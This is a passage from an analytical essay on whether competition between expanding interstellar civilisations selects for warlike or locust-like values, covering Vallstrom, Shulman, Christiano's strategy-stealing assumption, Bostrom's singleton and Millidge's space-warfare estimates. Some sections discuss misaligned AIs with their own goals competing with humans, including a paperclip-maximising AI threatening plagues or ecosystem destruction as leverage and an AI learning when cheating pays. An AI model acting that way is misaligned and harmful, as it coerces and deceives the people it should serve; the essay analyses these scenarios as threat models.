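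| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Warning at 10,000 light years | Distance the expansion has covered when first seen | Distance covered when the observer's ships meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 years | 5,000 light years | about 6,700 light years |
| 90% | about 1,100 years | 9,000 light years | about 9,500 light years |
| 99% | about 100 years | 9,900 light years | about 9,950 light years |

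A fast aggressor would have the resources of a region thousands of light years across before this observer could attack it. For a neighbour 100 light years away, every figure is a hundred times smaller, so its ships would meet an expansion at half light speed when the expansion had covered only about 67 light years. But this neighbour would have just 100 years of warning, or about one year if the expansion moved at 99% of light speed. Neighbours close enough to stop a fast aggressor while it is small would therefore need to have their weapons ready beforehand.

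They would also have to agree to act. Each has a reason to leave the effort and risk to the others, and messages between them travel no faster than the news of the attack. Some might hide instead. Nautilus mentions the possibility that aggressive species have destroyed one another's home planets and that everyone else is hiding. Brin discusses a galaxy-wide quarantine to protect young worlds from contact, and objects that it seems to need a cultural uniformity that is hard to achieve when signals are so slow. The same difficulty applies to policing. Stars also orbit the centre of the galaxy at different rates, so neighbours drift apart, and within ten million years the Sun could pass from a region of environmentalists into the territory of a less scrupulous species.

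Neighbours may also be unable to tell a conqueror from a peaceful settler until it attacks. If they wait for proof, they may act too late, but if they strike on suspicion, they are starting a war to gain security, which makes them warlike in the sense used here. This kind of policing would favour civilisations that expand slowly, hide well or belong to the alliance, whatever their attitude to violence.

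### Cooperation in old societies and advanced AI

Sagan and Newman expect violent civilisations to destroy themselves. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) argues that evolution rewards cooperation, and increasingly so as societies grow richer. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that we see no sign of other intelligent life even though the galaxy seems to offer many places for it.

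Vallstrom begins with two pairs of foragers. In each pair, one forager finds a great deal of food and the other finds none. In the first pair the lucky forager shares, and the other survives to return the favour when luck changes. In the second pair the lucky forager keeps everything and the partner starves, so nobody is left to help when the survivor later finds nothing. The lucky forager loses little by sharing because the last portion of a large haul is worth much less than the first. Vallstrom expects these diminishing returns to make cooperation easier as wealth rises. They would also weaken the motive for taking over a whole galaxy, since the extra resources would add little to anyone's welfare.

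He tested part of this idea in a simulation. In each round, one player first proposes how to divide a sum of money or goods, and the gains have diminishing returns. The program then ranks the players by how cooperative they are and pairs them for a second game. The most cooperative player in the top half plays the most cooperative in the bottom half, the second most cooperative in each half play each other, and so on. Over many rounds, offers settle at around half the total. They rise above half if cooperative partners also increase what the proposer gains.

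The simulation's result depends largely on its pairing rule, which guarantees that a generous player gets a better partner. Foragers who know one another may choose partners this way, but civilisations thousands of light years apart could not easily do so. The simulation also leaves out war, so no player can rob or kill another, or profit from destroying a stranger it will never deal with again. It therefore supports the claim that cooperation can spread among partners who need each other, but does not show what happens when one side would be better off without the other.

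The evidence from human behaviour is mixed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Vallstrom notes that rejecting unfair offers promotes cooperation by punishing those who make them, and that people do so less often when the sum is larger. He takes this as evidence that wealth encourages cooperation, because a given sum matters less to a richer person. Some studies also found that proposers offer a smaller share as the sum grows, and in some experiments people were more willing to lie for a larger reward. All these findings suggest that people cooperate less when more is at stake, so wealth may not help if the stakes grow with it. Vallstrom also cites evidence that people have become less violent over time, along with a study that could not show statistically that war deaths per head have declined.

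Whether expansion brings diminishing returns depends on what a civilisation wants. A person gains little from a tenth house, but a civilisation that wants as many happy lives as possible, or as many copies of itself, may value the billionth star system as much as the first. A civilisation that wants security may also keep valuing new systems if each one makes a rival less dangerous.

Vallstrom extends the argument to "super-AIs", artificial minds far more capable than humans, which he expects to replace many old biological societies. They would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things if they evolved under similar conditions, and their long lives might strengthen that pressure. An AI that has no peers, or that can copy itself whenever it needs a partner, would not meet those conditions. Vallstrom also claims that AI based on neural networks can adopt the moral solutions found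 by evolution. This shows at most that such an AI could learn to cooperate, and it might also learn when cheating would benefit it.

Vallstrom thinks cooperation tends to develop along with technology, so nuclear war should destroy too few societies to explain why we haven't detected other civilisations. This conflicts with Sagan and Newman's view, because if most civilisations survive their weapons, self-destruction removes few of the violent ones. Peaceful civilisations would then owe their success to the pressure to cooperate, which would have to affect nearly every civilisation.

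The silence is weak evidence for such a pressure. Vallstrom assumes that old societies or super-AIs probably exist, and since we see no galaxy-spanning civilisation, he infers that they must be restrained. But we would also see none if no old societies or super-AIs existed. His plan for settling the Milky Way, with probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, takes about 500,000 years if it starts near the centre. If the galaxy does contain many old societies, then over billions of years none within reach of us can have carried out such a plan and left traces we would recognise.

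## The case that competition need not decide a civilisation's values

Sagan and Newman expected violent civilisations to destroy themselves, and Vallstrom expected nearly every civilisation to come under pressure to cooperate. Another reply to the selection argument, which relies on neither claim, is that the civilisations that compete hardest do win, but one with good values can compete as hard as any other.

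The researcher Carl Shulman made this case in 2012 with two imaginary neighbours who begin to settle an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, which produces little welfare, or even misery. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could travel at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies they could reach, and only then start using their resources for happy lives.

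### How much good values slow a ship

To carry out this plan, the Eudaimonians' probes need instructions for what to do once the race is over, and the instructions add weight. Shulman compared them with everything else a probe has to carry. It needs an artificial intelligence to guide it, detailed maps of the sky and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The extra instructions might add one part in a billion to that. Fuel, shielding and machinery would weigh far more than the data, so Shulman thought the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion:

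10,000,000,000 light years × 1/1,000,000,000,000 = 0.01 light years

After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be about four days behind. Random events such as meteorite impacts would matter far more than that delay.

If good values slowed a ship by 1%, the same calculation would give a lag of 100 million light years, about a thousand times the width of the Milky Way. The Eudaimonians could then lose nearly everything, because a faster neighbour can spread around a slower one and close it in. If the faster side's ships can fly straight past the slower side's stars, the slower side keeps a ball of space with a radius of roughly d ÷ 2p, where d is the distance between the two homes and p is the speed penalty. If the ships have to stop for fuel and the slower side denies them its stars, they must go around, and the slower side keeps more.

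The table assumes that the homes are 10 light years apart, as in Shulman's example, and that both sides start at the same time. The last two columns give the slower side's share of a region 16.5 billion light years in radius, Ord's figure for how far humanity can still reach.

| Speed penalty | Lag after 10 billion light years | Share if rivals can fly past | Share if rivals must go around |
|---|---|---|---|
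| One in a trillion | 0.01 light years | almost 50% | almost 50% |
| One in a billion | 10 light years | about 3% | almost 50% |
| One in a million | 10,000 light years | almost nothing | about 49% |
| 0.1% | 10 million light years | almost nothing | about 14% |
| 1% | 100 million light years | almost nothing | almost nothing |

Shulman's estimate leaves a wide margin for error, but a civilisation that insisted on sending living people with all their supplies might well exceed that margin. Distance between the two civilisations' homes also helps the slower side. If the homes were a billion light years apart, a civilisation with a 1% penalty would still get about 44% of the region. Small handicaps are therefore much more dangerous among neighbouring settlements than between civilisations that arose in different galaxies. Shulman recognised that in an endless universe without cosmic expansion,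 even a penalty of one in a trillion would eventually be too much.

The Locusts might also gain speed by wasting resources. Shulman imagined them dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, just so they could send their leading ships advice that made the ships very slightly faster for a while. He expected the Eudaimonians to copy such measures as long as these won more resources than they consumed. The Eudaimonians could stop as the universe filled up and fewer places remained to be won, since a colony at the outer limit has nowhere to send ships and so no reason to spend resources on speed.

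Hanson replied that this could work for a civilisation that controlled a large part of the frontier at the start. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else while leaving its sites unused until they were too far behind the frontier to affect the race, which would take a great deal of foresight and self-control. Someone answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This answer works for a machine with fixed instructions, but less well for a colony where new generations wonder why they should wait.

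Another participant asked who would pay for probes that create happiness billions of light years away, when the builders get nothing from it. The participant also worried that the probes might suffer. If a stranded probe experienced running out of energy as something like starvation, the race itself could cause a great deal of misery. The reply was that probes consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation. Later happiness would therefore plausibly outweigh the suffering on the way, but nobody knows how much such machines would experience.

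### The strategy-stealing assumption

Shulman's argument is an instance of a more general principle, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano stated for a contest on Earth in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposed that AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later how to use it.

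The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a sure way to win. An extra move never hurts, so if there were such a method, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too, and both would be certain to win, which is impossible. Christiano builds on a similar symmetry argument by Jessica Taylor. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and together they should keep 99% of the total.

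On this argument, copying lets a civilisation keep its share of resources but not increase it. A peaceful civilisation that starts with a tenth of its rival's resources can expect to stay at about a tenth, however well it copies. Christiano also notes that some strategies work only for a majority. For example, an agent that prefers to collaborate with others who share its values gains more when those values are common.

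Strategy-stealing also protects a civilisation's final goals but not necessarily its conduct. The Eudaimonians can copy fast ships, strong defences and careful planning and remain peaceful. But if the Locusts' best strategy is a surprise attack, Eudaimonians who copy it become warlike, even if they fill the conquered stars with happy people. The strategy-stealing assumption could therefore hold perfectly in a universe where only warlike civilisations survive. Peace can survive too only if the winning strategies do not require starting wars.

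Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to start from, though not strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The programmer Wei Dai suggested in the discussion that it was really a goal, something people should work to make true. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for arguments, and that he would welcome a separate name for the goal. A civilisation planning its expansion would have good reason to treat it as a goal, because it could choose designs and institutions that reduce any competitive disadvantage its values create.

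One of the failures Christiano describes arises when people spend resources on things other than future influence. Suppose an AI starts with 1% of all resources and invests everything in influencing the future, while humans invest only a tenth of theirs and live on the rest. The AI then makes 1 part in 10.9 of the total investment, so it gets about 9% of the future influence instead of 1%. Christiano expects this to be a one-time loss, and suggests that a majority might recover some of it, for example by taxing savers. The Eudaimonians would have to accept this loss to have any happy lives before the race is over.

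A similar trade-off can wear values away gradually. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) points out that the pressure that leads developers in a race to cut corners on safety, a familiar worry, applies to anything people value that makes them less competitive. He gives privacy and relative equality as possible present-day examples. He calls the result value erosion, and warns that in the long run it could lead to the spread of countries, companies or AIs that lock in bad values. An interview with him by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, describes how pressure from the fitter group eventually makes the others adopt its ways or lose their resources to it.

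Strategy-stealing and value erosion both involve copying a rival, but in value erosion the copier gives up something it cares about. A civilisation can adopt its rival's engines without such a loss, but if it abolishes privacy because its rival has, it may keep its territory and lose part of the reason for wanting it. Postponing a value works only if it can be restored later, and after a million years under institutions that did without it, there may be no one left who wants it.

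### Races that agreement can end

In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumed that machines will eventually do almost all work better than humans, and asked whether human values could still compete. He gave the example of a parent who hires a guard to protect a child. The guard does the work, but the parent's care for the child directs it, and replacing the guard with a better one does not change what the parent wants.

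Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two ways in which competition can go wrong. In one, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. Two civilisations racing to settle the same galaxies may burn a large part of what they are competing for, although both would prefer a slower race. Two rivals may build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would prefer small ones.

Agreement can solve problems of this kind, because nobody wants the waste. The parties need credible, lasting commitments. These are difficult to make, but Carlsmith is optimistic that advanced technology will make them easier. Slow signals would still make agreements between distant civilisations hard to negotiate and enforce.

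The problem is harder when some values are a competitive disadvantage. Whoever lacks those values then benefits from the wasteful competition and has no reason to agree to end it.

### When good values are a handicap

Carlsmith's main example is a more demanding version of the Locusts, in which burning a whole galaxy makes ships 1% faster on the way to the next one. The Eudaimonians wouldn't want to do this, because they need galaxies for people to live in. Even an agent that cares only about making paperclips, a stock example of an AI with a worthless goal, would want to keep the material. The Locusts lose nothing by burning it, and no one can offer them a deal to stop, because they want rapid consumption.

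The Eudaimonians could still limit their losses by burning galaxies too, for part of the way. Half the volume of a sphere lies in roughly the outer fifth of its radius, which for the reachable region is a layer about 3.4 billion light years deep. If the Eudaimonians matched the locusts' speed until they reached this layer and then slowed by 1%, they would finish at most about 34 million light years behind. They would have burned half of their territory and saved the other half. If they held half the region, they would have a quarter of all resources left for happy lives, compared with half if nobody had burned anything.

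The severity of the problem depends on the physics of settlement, in which Carlsmith does not claim expertise, and on whether settlers can defend what they hold. People often tell him confidently that settlers can, and one commenter on the talk put the chance at perhaps 80%, but he is less sure. If defence took a lot of resources, the Eudaimonians would also need large arsenals, and they could not agree on arms limits with the locusts if the locusts enjoyed building weapons.

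#### Limits on means

A civilisation may refuse to lie, steal or harm innocent people even when doing so would help it win. Carlsmith remarks that the side with such scruples usually wins anyway in fiction, but might not in reality. The most competitive strategy could also involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. The success of liberal societies is some evidence against this, but he notes that this evidence covers only about a hundred years and a small part of possible political arrangements.

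Scruples can also be an advantage. Agreements depend on trust, so a civilisation that never breaks its word may find partners that a ruthless one cannot. This helps only if others can verify its honesty and have something to gain from working with it.

#### Vulnerable dependants

A civilisation that cares about fragile beings has to protect them. In Christiano's example, an AI that wants only paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or destroy the ecosystems that humans rely on. Humans could not make the same threat. As a last resort, they might put people in storage and revive them later, though he doubts this will be necessary. Machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so they may be vulnerable too.

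Besides physical harm, a civilisation faces the danger of manipulation. If its machines do whatever certain people want, a rival can redirect the machines by manipulating those people. Isolation would protect them, but Christiano expects most people to consider it a great sacrifice. Some values may also spread more easily than others. For example, people may adopt a simple slogan more readily than a complicated ideal.

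#### Time to reflect

Agents who stop to consider what is worth doing may fall behind those who do not. How much they lose depends on how far away their rivals are. If two civilisations are 10 light years apart and one deliberates for a little over ten years, the other's fastest ships can reach its home before it has launched any. If they are a billion light years apart and travel near the speed of light, a million-year delay moves the boundary where they meet by only about half a million light years, or 0.05% of the distance between them.

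The slower thinkers could also launch their probes before they finish thinking. Shulman suggested that the probes might carry an instruction to obey orders sent later. Even orders sent a million years after the first probes would reach almost all the same galaxies. The probes would need a reliable way to recognise genuine orders, or a rival could send false ones.

Some decisions cannot wait that long. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk warned that a race to launch probes could leave too little time to set up safeguards everywhere. The commenter's example was vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy whatever it reached. If anyone could trigger it, even an agent with few resources could ruin everything unless somebody prevented it at every site. Christiano describes how agents could use such a power in bargaining. If 1% of agents threaten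 to destroy the world unless they receive half of it, the other 99% cannot gain anything by making the same threat.

#### Indifference to changing values

Some agents may not mind if their descendants want something different. They don't need to spend resources checking on their descendants, whereas a civilisation that wants its values to last has to keep doing so. Christiano considers value change across generations the most important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the distant future could do little to bring them about, while one who wanted later generations to have whatever they thought best only had to help prevent disaster.

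These cases do not all favour bad values, since a cruel civilisation may have its own taboos or treasure something as fragile as people. Carlsmith concedes that he can choose the rival from among all possible values, so it would be surprising if none had an advantage. The competitors that actually arise may not include the dangerous ones. He also doubts that competitors form a single ranking. A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A, and the winner can depend on the environment, as with a shark that would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land.

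### Accurate copies and changing minds

Even if the Eudaimonians can match an outside rival, their own colonies might turn into locusts. Shulman thought digital copying makes this easier to prevent than in living things. Suppose each bit in an exabyte of data has a one in a million chance of changing. A single copy would then contain about 8 trillion errors. If a probe keeps nine independent copies and takes the majority value for each bit, the chance of even one error in the whole exabyte falls to about one in a billion. After 10,000 generations it would still be only about one in 100,000. Error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with much less duplication.

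The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, agrees that an advanced society could prevent random copying errors, for example by using encryption so that almost any accidental change would destroy a self-replicating machine before it could evolve. But he argues that new kinds of agents could also appear when existing ones learn, mature, take up new ideas, enhance their abilities or combine parts of different minds, with unforeseen results. To rule out every dangerous variant, a society might have to ban experiments and reforms. It would also have to deal with people who already want to multiply whatever the consequences, and Bostrom sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

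He illustrates the danger with uploads, minds copied from human brains into computers. An upload can buy help from specialised programs, first with arithmetic, then with language, and eventually with decisions about its own life. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves are less efficient, so over time the others outcompete them. The result could be an immensely productive society with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario, the workers remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks, because play and friendship no longer help them compete.

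Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those who keep their consciousness and their interest in such things. Competitors might take their resources until they died out, or they might survive without shrinking in number but hold an ever smaller share of the total. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because so many resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to something else.

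Bostrom argues that markets might not protect eudaemonic agents, even though many people would pay for a future with joy in it. Powerful competitors may rob these agents or persuade governments to change the law, and nobody yet owns the resources of unsettled space. Preferences may also change over time. And a future full of happy people benefits everyone who cares about it, whether or not they contributed, so each person is tempted to let others pay.

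Eudaemonic agents might survive an open war. Bostrom sees no reason why they should all fight on one side and all their competitors on the other. If advanced minds can make permanent and verifiable commitments, coalitions may bargain for members when war breaks out, and some eudaemonic agents could obtain lasting protection from the winning coalition. Their survival would then depend on choosing the right allies early.

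### The singleton

Bostrom argues that if competition does tend towards such outcomes, the only way to avoid them in the long run is to change which traits bring success. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidise minds that keep them, so that happy lives are no longer a competitive disadvantage. It would not have to abolish all other kinds of agent, many of which could be useful.

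In his view, a government with rivals could not keep this up. If it supported activities that do not increase its power, it would fall behind governments that supported only those that do, and selection would continue among governments instead of individuals. If the policy reduced its growth by 1% per generation relative to an equal rival, its share of their combined resources would fall from half to about 27% after 100 generations and to less than 1% after 500. A government that foresaw this might give up the policy long before then.

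Bostrom therefore concludes that control over evolution requires a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement.

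A singleton could keep its laws in force across space by building a basic desire to obey them into every colonist and requiring the colonists to do the same for their descendants. Checks on new colonists could become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection kept falling. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might delay large-scale settlement until it had mastered the necessary methods. A civilisation alone in its region would lose little by waiting, according to Ord's figures. If this lock-in succeeded, however, it would also preserve any mistake in the original laws.

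This solution works only as far as the singleton's power extends. Several singletons can exist if they are too far apart to affect one another. If two can meet, they are competitors, and the same pressure returns. An audience member asked Carlsmith what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained competition at home encountered aliens that had not. He answered that if those aliens were fully developed power-maximisers, the restrained civilisation would lose or get caught in arms races and other waste. He guesses that life is so rare that humanity will meet nobody. In a crowded universe, a peaceful singleton would have to keep up with its rivals, which would limit the resources it could devote to protecting its values.

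However, the 1% loss per generation in the example matters little if two singletons divide the reachable galaxies after two or three long-range launches. A singleton could be very inefficient by the standards of internal competition and still keep most of its share.

### The price of control

To stop locusts from arising or growing, a society would have to forbid people from creating certain kinds of minds. It might also have to restrict reproduction, space settlement, technical progress or military strength. Carlsmith compares this with the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Someone might accept these measures from an ideal government, but the government they get could be totalitarian or merely incompetent, and it could impose a single culture that stops learning. Bostrom also warns that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global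 and permanent.

Carlsmith is also unsure that such control is possible. It would require great foresight about conflicts within the society and changes in its surroundings, and selection operates at many levels at once. A person who seeks money to help others may come to want it for its own sake. If people like that gain influence, a society can move towards locust values by small steps, without anyone creating a locust. Preventing this while still letting people grow and change their minds is much harder than banning locusts.

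An audience member suggested a milder rule that would let every kind of value flourish except those of locusts. Carlsmith agreed that the problem becomes easier if only a narrow range of values is dangerous, but one would first have to check all the other ways strategy-stealing can fail. Societies may need some of these controls anyway, to stop sadists from creating victims or to restrict access to weapons that could destroy everything.

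### Life among the locusts

How much control is worth accepting depends partly on how bad the alternative would be. Carlsmith thinks a locust world may be less bleak than the usual picture of a lifeless mass of machines copying themselves. Locusts that compete with one another need spaceships and have to solve new problems faster than their rivals, so they would probably be extremely intelligent. Nobody knows whether every mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts is conscious, but if so, a locust world would be full of consciousness.

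Carlsmith is less hopeful about other goods. Pleasure might accompany getting what one wants, but this connection seems weaker to him. Cooperation may be an advantage, and some people hope that love and friendship come with it, but the advantage comes from cooperating with those who have something to offer, and the weak may have nothing. Some people see beauty in anything that works well, but he does not find missiles, for example, very beautiful.

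Evolution has also produced play and art, which look useless. Bostrom considers the possibility that they survive because they are hard to fake: an animal that can sustain an extravagant display must be healthy, and a witty person must have a working brain. The same might hold for future minds, but he gives reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads can reproduce by copying. An auditor able to inspect a mind directly could certify its abilities using fewer resources than a display such as a song would take. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

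A locust world might be varied. People who dislike the idea of a universe filled with identical paperclips may prefer one where competitors keep developing new strategies, as species do in an ecosystem. Carlsmith suggests that we might feel about it much as we feel about nature today, which contains both splendid and terrible things. But he notes that the locusts would still have war even in this more hopeful version. He still thinks that unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that the best futures require a good deal of constraint, at least on locusts.

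## Whether attacking another civilisation would pay

The selection argument works only if attackers gain more than they lose. Strategists discuss this in terms of the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. The balance varies with terrain and technology, as Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* explains. Mountains favour the defender and open country favours the attacker, and some people argue that the machine gun gave defenders the advantage in First World War trenches.

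The balance between attack and defence determines how much a peaceful civilisation must put into defence to make conquest not worth attempting. Suppose the defender puts a share d of its resources into defence, and an attacker must use k units to overcome each unit of defence. As fractions of the defender's resources, conquest then uses k × d and gains at most 1 − d, so the attacker loses more than it gains once d exceeds 1 ÷ (k + 1). If k is 1, the defender has to put half of its resources into defence. If k is 10, about 9% is enough, and if k is 1,000, about 0.1%.

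In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge considers whether attack or defence would have the advantage in a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. He assumes two civilisations of roughly equal strength that have each filled their galaxy and reached the limits of technology under known physics. He leaves out alliances, espionage and hacking, and warns that he is not a physicist. He concludes that a prepared defender needs far less energy than its attacker, so a war of conquest would probably use up more resources than it could gain.

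### Lasers

A laser strike gives no warning, because the first light to arrive is the attack. Millidge imagines every star surrounded by a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures the star's light, with equipment that turns the captured energy into a beam. He expects nearly all the power to arrive, because the space between galaxies is so empty. He supposes an attacker could aim about 10³⁵ watts at one small region. That is the output of some 250 million Sun-like stars, but only about a quarter of one per cent of Ord's figure for a whole galaxy.

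Two of his numbers are wrong. He says that such a beam could vaporise the Earth in 10 microseconds. Pulling the planet apart takes about 10³² joules, which at 10³⁵ watts means a thousandth of a second, a hundred times longer. Rob Wiblin, who presented the essay in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, also gives a time in microseconds. This makes no practical difference to the Earth, but the other error concerns the size of the weapon. A beam spreads as it travels, and it spreads less if it leaves from a wider source:

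radius of the spot = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the source

A source of infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre would have to be about 290 million km wide, roughly twice the distance between the Earth and the Sun, to hit a spot 100 km in radius from 2.5 million light years away. Millidge suggests a width of thousands of kilometres, but a source 5,000 km wide would spread its light over a radius of almost 6 million km. The same limit applies to telescopes, yet he calculates that an array would have to be 100 Earth-Sun distances wide to make out details of 1 km in Andromeda.

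*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of the essay, points out the error but overcorrects it. It gives a width of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, hundreds to thousands of times the width that a 100-km spot requires.

A civilisation that can build Dyson spheres could still build the larger laser. A disc two Earth-Sun distances wide has only a quarter of the area of a Dyson sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun. If it sent out the Sun's entire output, the light at its surface would be four times as strong as sunlight on Earth. But the builders would have to keep the whole disc aligned to within a fraction of a wavelength, which is much harder than Millidge suggests.

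Aiming is a bigger problem than focusing. An attacker in Andromeda sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. To place a 100-km spot on a star system after five million years, the attacker would have to know the system's speed to better than a billionth of a metre per second. With a beam wide enough to cover everything within the Earth's orbit, it would need to know the speed only to about a millimetre per second. At 10³⁵ watts, that beam would still deliver enough energy to pull the Earth apart in about six days. Planets and Dyson spheres are therefore vulnerable even if the attacker's predictions are much less precise than Millidge assumes.

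A target that moves at random is far safer. Suppose a space habitat changes its velocity once, by 10 metres per second, just after giving off the light that the attacker will use to aim. If we ignore gravity, the habitat could be anywhere within a sixth of a light year of its predicted position when the beam arrives. If the attacker spread all 10³⁵ watts over that area, the light reaching the habitat would be about nine times as strong as sunlight on Earth, and a mirror could reflect it. Billions of habitats could do the same, each moving in a different direction.

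Millidge's defender would therefore take its stars apart, store the hydrogen as fuel, and live in billions of small habitats on irregular orbits. Attacking it, he writes, would be like trying to "punch holes in a fog". Scattering would make the defender less efficient, and would also slow its thinking if the inhabitants are computers, since large minds work fastest when their parts are close together. The defender has to scatter before it sees a threat, because a laser gives no warning. A peaceful civilisation may therefore have to accept some of these losses even if nobody ever attacks it.

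The critique also objects that a galaxy-wide laser array could not coordinate during a battle, because signals take too long to cross it. The delay rules out quick changes of plan, but separate arrays around each star could still fire on a timetable agreed long before. The critique further rejects Millidge's suggestion that defenders could shelter behind a black hole, because the hole's gravity bends passing light inwards and can concentrate it behind the hole. This second objection is sound, but the defenders he describes don't need such shelters.

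### Relativistic projectiles

An attacker can deal with moving targets by sending projectiles that use sensors and small engines to correct their course. They don't need explosives, because anything that hits a habitat at 90% of the speed of light will destroy it. Millidge expects an attacker to send enormous numbers of them, in many sizes, with larger ones splitting into swarms as they approach.

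However, the projectiles arrive after the light from their launch. At 90% of light speed, a defender in the next galaxy could have up to 278,000 years of warning. At 99% this falls to about 25,000 years, but each projectile then takes almost five times as much energy to launch. An attacker that wants its lasers and projectiles to strike together has to send the projectiles first and risk being noticed.

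It is uncertain whether anyone would notice an attack. The attacker can keep its projectiles cold and dark, and direct their heat away from the target. The defender can place sensors far outside its galaxy and scatter dust along likely routes, which would damage projectiles and make them glow. Millidge thinks the defender has the advantage, but does not consider it guaranteed. Even a projectile first seen 1,000 light years away would give the defender 111 years of warning.

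Once the defender has found a projectile, it only has to push the projectile slightly off course. It can heat one side with a laser, so that material boils off and pushes the projectile the other way, and blind the sensors so that the projectile cannot correct its path. According to the anonymous critique, however, even this push would take a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules for a projectile of a billion kilograms that is one light hour away. But at 90% of light speed, the projectile has a kinetic energy of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ joules, more than a million times as much.

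The critique also gives the defender too much time, which partly offsets this. It assumes 4,000 seconds, the time the projectile takes to cover one light hour. A defender at the target sees the projectile only 400 seconds before impact, and a laser beam takes almost half of that time to reach it. The push would therefore have to be about 20 times as strong, using roughly 1/60,000 of the projectile's energy. If the defender fired a thousand shots at decoys or empty space for every one that hit a real projectile, the attacker would still use about 60 times as much energy as the defender.

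One weakness of this comparison is that the defender's lasers and sensors are targets too. Millidge's attacker tries to destroy them early and overwhelm the rest with projectiles from many directions. It would be almost blind, because it could not see the results of its opening strike until 2.5 million years after the beams landed. The defender needs many spare lasers and sensors, some of them hidden and switched off for millions of years.

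### Invasion fleets

An attacker that wants territory eventually has to slow down to land something there. A ship that brakes with rockets must carry the fuel all the way. If its exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship travelling at 90% of light speed needs a mass of about 2.5 million tonnes when it starts braking for every tonne that comes to rest. At half the speed of light it needs only 243 tonnes, but the slower approach gives the defender more warning.

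A magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging against thin gas, needs no fuel. Whether a ship brakes with a sail or with fuel, it gives off energy that the defender can see, and Millidge estimates that a large fleet would spend thousands of years braking. Peaceful settlers have to brake too, so a civilisation that can settle distant galaxies can probably also deliver an invasion force, although that force, unlike settlers arriving in an empty galaxy, can come under fire.

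The invaders would face an opponent with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of light years away. In Millidge's scenario, the invaders therefore arrive late in the war, as small self-replicating probes that hide in damaged regions. If they survive, they can build lasers inside the defender's galaxy, where the targeting delay is thousands of years instead of millions. The defender has to find every colony while the bombardment continues.

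### Exceptions to the defender's advantage

Millidge's conclusion depends on how well the target has prepared. A civilisation that keeps its people on planets and its industry around stars could lose nearly everything in a first strike, and humanity is currently a much easier target than such a civilisation. Wiblin thinks we could scatter backups of our civilisation around the solar system within a thousand years.

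Some attackers may also not care whether they gain from war. Since neither side can easily destroy the other, one that hated its neighbour could bombard it indefinitely using a small share of its energy. The futurist Anders Sandberg suggests in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space* that a civilisation that cares only about reducing suffering might try to take resources away from a neighbour whose society contains some pain, even if the neighbour insists that life there is good on the whole. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that an attacker with a specific demand like this might get what it wants with less effort by negotiating.

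The defender's advantage is also smaller at shorter distances. The table repeats the earlier calculations for several distances, assuming the attacker uses the full output of one Sun-like star.

| Distance in light years | Age of targeting information when the beam lands | Distance moved after a 10 m/s change of speed | Strength of the beam if spread over that area | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
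|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 years | 6.3 million km | about 2,300 times sunlight on Earth | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 2,000 years | 630 million km | about a quarter of sunlight | 111 years |
| 100,000 | 200,000 years | 63 billion km | about 1/40,000 of sunlight | 11,000 years |
| 2.5 million | 5 million years | 1.6 trillion km | about 1/27,000,000 of sunlight | 278,000 years |

Between neighbouring stars, an attacker using the output of a single star can burn a habitat without knowing exactly where it is. A habitat 10 light years away would have to change its speed by about 500 metres per second to make the attacker spread the beam until it was only as strong as sunlight. That is feasible, and Millidge thinks the defender keeps a small advantage even at this range. But the defender has much less margin for error than at longer ranges, and the attacker learns far sooner what its shots have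 hit.

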